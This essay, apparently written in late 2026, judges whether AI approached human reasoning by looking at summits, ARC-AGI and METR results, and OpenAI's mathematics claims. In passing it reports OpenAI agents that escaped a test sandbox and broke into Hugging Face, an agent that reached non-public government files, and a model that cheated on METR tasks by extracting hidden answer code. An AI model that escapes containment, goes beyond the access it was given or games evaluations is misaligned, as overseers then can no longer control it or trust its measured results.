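The policies Mitsotakis defended did not depend on forecasts of human-level AI. He talked about age checks to protect children online, deepfakes in the next Greek election, and a supercomputer for start-ups at Lavrio, one of the EU's first seven AI factories.

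### The summits of 2026

Altman told leaders at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of true superintelligence might be only "a couple of years" away. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* called this the most aggressive timeline of any speaker there. It also reported that Hassabis and LeCun had questioned at the summit the day before whether current designs could reach AGI at all.

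The French president, Emmanuel Macron, spoke on the same day as Altman. According to The Statesman's *‘AI for geopolitics’*, he said that the world was "clearly at the beginning of a huge acceleration" and that earlier speakers had described it perfectly. Those speakers might have been executives, his host Narendra Modi, or both. Macron gave no year in that sentence, and his accompanying example was a Mumbai street vendor who can now take digital payments, which has little to do with superintelligence.

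By June, Macron was more concerned about access to existing models. At a G7 lunch with Altman and other AI executives, WGAU reported, he warned that American companies could lose value if they cut off foreign customers, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. His argument, like von der Leyen's at the same summit, did not depend on a forecast of AI progress.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI created by the General Assembly, told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. In response, the French foreign minister asked for an international framework and China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency procedures, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs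 press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Neither is quoted giving a date for human-level AI.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, cited an incident that Narayan also described, involving an OpenAI agent on a government website. While the Council met, he told reporters in New York that the agent had reached non-public files, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Like Narayan's, his case for caution did not depend on any forecast of when human-level AI would arrive.

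### Trump's rejection of the warnings

Trump disagreed with the executives. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development in an essay, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". The Hindustan Times article *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* does not report him giving any evidence for this.

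Trump's "won't happen" was also a forecast, and a more confident one than von der Leyen's. If he meant human extinction, his view was close to that of the superforecasters, though they put the chance above zero. If he meant AI agents acting outside their makers' control, that had already happened in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

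He accepted the executives' view of AI's importance while dismissing their warnings about it. Nine days later he told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", Arab News reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator in the Security Council, arguing that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", though that lack of understanding would make it just as hard to rule out the dangers the executives warn about.

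## What tests in 2025 and 2026 showed about "human reasoning"

With less than a month of 2026 left, there is enough evidence to judge von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning this year, but the answer depends on what she meant. She could have meant that AI would roughly match people on hard reasoning tests, which is the easiest standard to meet, that it would do long professional tasks reliably, which is harder, or that it would match people across all cognitive work, which is the hardest.

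### Hard reasoning tests

The non-profit ARC Prize designs puzzles that most people can solve but AI models at first cannot. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, a model sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best models scored about 3% when von der Leyen spoke. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI has reported 95% by its own measurement.

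ARC Prize released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out what each action does and what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

The scoring is stricter than a simple count of games solved. For each level a model completes, it earns

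(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 20 actions where a person needed 10 therefore gets 25%. At launch the person in question was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize also planned to stop a model at five times the human count, in which case any completed level would earn at least 4% (1/5 squared). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, so it can have completed only about a tenth of the levels at most, after allowing for the extra weight on later levels.

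| Model | Score with the standard setup | Score with the developer's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto called the 7.8% scandalously bad, because people reliably score above 90%, and also scandalously good, because the previous OpenAI model had scored less than half a percent three months earlier. He noted that if the trend continued, the test would be out of date by the end of the year. In September, Astra came close to making it so.

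The two columns differ because of the *harness*, the software around a model that controls things such as what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness lets OpenAI's model keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense a long history. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to this software, but the model matters too, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings.

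The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing developers, but 99.9% may be fairer for comparing AI with people, because nobody makes a human player forget their reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the test, instead accepted general settings that any customer can use and ruled out software built for the test. An earlier experiment supports his distinction, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

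With its own memory settings, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its staff had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

A high score might still reflect practice on this kind of puzzle. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder reports that the model did less well on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it tied with two other models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. On one Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still.

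Results in mathematics were similar. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* gives 97.6% for Astra. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't account for a rise of that size.

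### The proofs of autumn 2026

Open problems are a better test than benchmarks in one respect, because nobody can train a model on an answer that doesn't exist yet. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had shown that smooth fluid motion can break down in a finite time. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step.

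The Lean version is good evidence for the theorem, but not for the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a school-level example. They gave Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of that proof. Astra found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of its own, which passed the computer check even though the argument it was supposed to confirm was wrong.

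Bastounis and his co-authors found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs.

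The result is also narrower than some headlines implied. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that the result covers fluids with an outside force acting on them and that the unforced problem remains open. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

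Outsiders have checked less of what OpenAI announced on 26 October. OpenAI said, among other things, that an unreleased model had proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. The committee said of the unpublished 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The physicist Edward Witten called the result a very important milestone, but said that it built on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s and that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job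 by the 1990s.

OpenAI did release its work on two other problems, one about rotating needles (the Kakeya conjecture) and one about how fast algorithms can run. The second claims to disprove a hypothesis from 1999. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis would examine that claim. Both results are best treated as unverified until outside experts report on them.

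The forecast held on the first reading, even without the October results. By September 2026, AI had at least approached human performance on reasoning tests, and it had surpassed most people on several. This would have been much less clear in March, when the best models could hardly play games that untrained people solved.

### Long professional tasks

A test question usually takes minutes or hours, while much professional work takes days. METR tries to measure how far AI has got with longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The organisation pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success:

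P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is called the model's "50% time horizon". It measures how difficult a task the model can manage. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

An employer would often want better odds than 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes these values from METR's data:

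| Model | Succeeds half the time at tasks of | Succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6 succeeded on about half of twelve-hour tasks, but reached 80% reliability only on tasks of little more than an hour. These two values imply that b is about 0.6, and on that curve the model would reach 95% reliability on tasks of about five minutes. The five-minute figure is rough because METR does not have enough short tasks to measure such high reliability. How much the gap matters depends on the work. An employer can run the model again until it succeeds if a program can check the answer, but a 50% success rate may save no time if a lawyer has to read forty pages to discover that the advice is wrong.

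The longest horizons are also the least trustworthy. METR warns that its values above 16 hours were unreliable because few of the tasks it was then using were long enough. In the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

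Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's chart may have overstated early progress and understated more recent progress.

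*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-5, released three months after von der Leyen's speech, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original scale. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the exact ratio between the two figures is uncertain, but the increase is very large.

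The same update found that models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the result. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

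Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who doubts that anyone can put a reliable number on AI risk, welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even METR's shorter horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, which involves messier tasks and shows far shorter horizons. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Naam was already sceptical of rapid self-improvement, but his figures are harder to dismiss because they come from companies with an interest in making their models look good. METR largely agrees that its horizons err on the high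 side. It says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in a day than to what an experienced employee could.

On the second reading, the forecast did not hold. AI now does some week-long software tasks, which few people expected in May 2025, but not reliably, and the evidence suggests it is worst at the judgement that makes up much of a professional's job. A defender could reply that von der Leyen only said "approach". If doing half the tasks in a few technical fields is close enough, she was right on this reading too, though most employers would probably not accept that standard from an employee.

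### All cognitive work

The dispute over the third reading has centred on Astra. At its launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. His claim was weaker than the article's headline. Huang was blunter and posted that "AGI has arrived", adding that 400,000 more of the processors his company sells were coming online next. In 2024 he had said that the answer depended on the definition, but this time he didn't give one.

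ARC Prize, whose test produced the most impressive score, declined to support the claim. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its staff called Astra meaningful progress but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most situations in life. Before any model came close to a perfect score, they had said that such a score would not prove a model was AGI.

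Astra also hasn't clearly met OpenAI's own, economic definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for it on GDPval, a test of tasks from paid work. On a version covering 44 occupations, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra ranked lower than its predecessor, according to Live Science. It also did worse on customer support and on reasoning across long documents, and its overall score on the company's index did not improve. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on a test of multistep business workflows. A system that matched people across all cognitive work should score higher unless people also fail most of the test, and Live Science gives no human score.

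Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, objected to how OpenAI presented the results. The company changed several published figures after the launch. It cut Astra's reported rate of made-up answers from 4.2% to 2.0%, then restored the original figure. Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes until the score peaks. Gary Marcus, who had criticised Klein's certainty about AGI the year before, also disputed the claim about Astra. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school has a more useful term, "jagged AGI", for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others.

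On this reading the forecast failed, because a system with uneven abilities does not match people across all cognitive work. Most of the researchers in the large surveys would have expected this result. Less than one month is left, and even two or three months of strong progress could not plausibly have closed gaps this wide.

### Whether the forecast was well supported

The forecast therefore came true, but only on its weakest reading. The scientists who called it "inaccurate" in November 2025 did not allow for even that. The test results of 2026 would have badly surprised anyone who had dismissed Amodei's date as pure marketing, and would have been less of a surprise to anyone who took his "as early as 2026" at face value, even though his full description of powerful AI has not come true.

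Whether the Commission had good grounds for the forecast in May 2025 depends only on what was known then. Of the three executives it cited, only Amodei had mentioned 2026. The ARC-AGI-2 score of about 3%, which apparently no one looked up, was evidence against the forecast. The forecast's success on reasoning tests may also be due as much to its vague wording as to foresight.

Better evidence was available two months before the speech, when METR published its first paper on time horizons in March 2025. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted six years of data much better than a straight line. The best models then had a 50% time horizon of about one hour, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, and this horizon was doubling roughly every seven months. Three more doublings would have brought it to about eight hours by the end of 2026. A speechwriter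 could have told the budget conference that, if this independently measured trend continued, AI might by then complete some day-long technical tasks about half the time. That would have been a sound argument for a flexible budget, though the forecast would have turned out to be too cautious.
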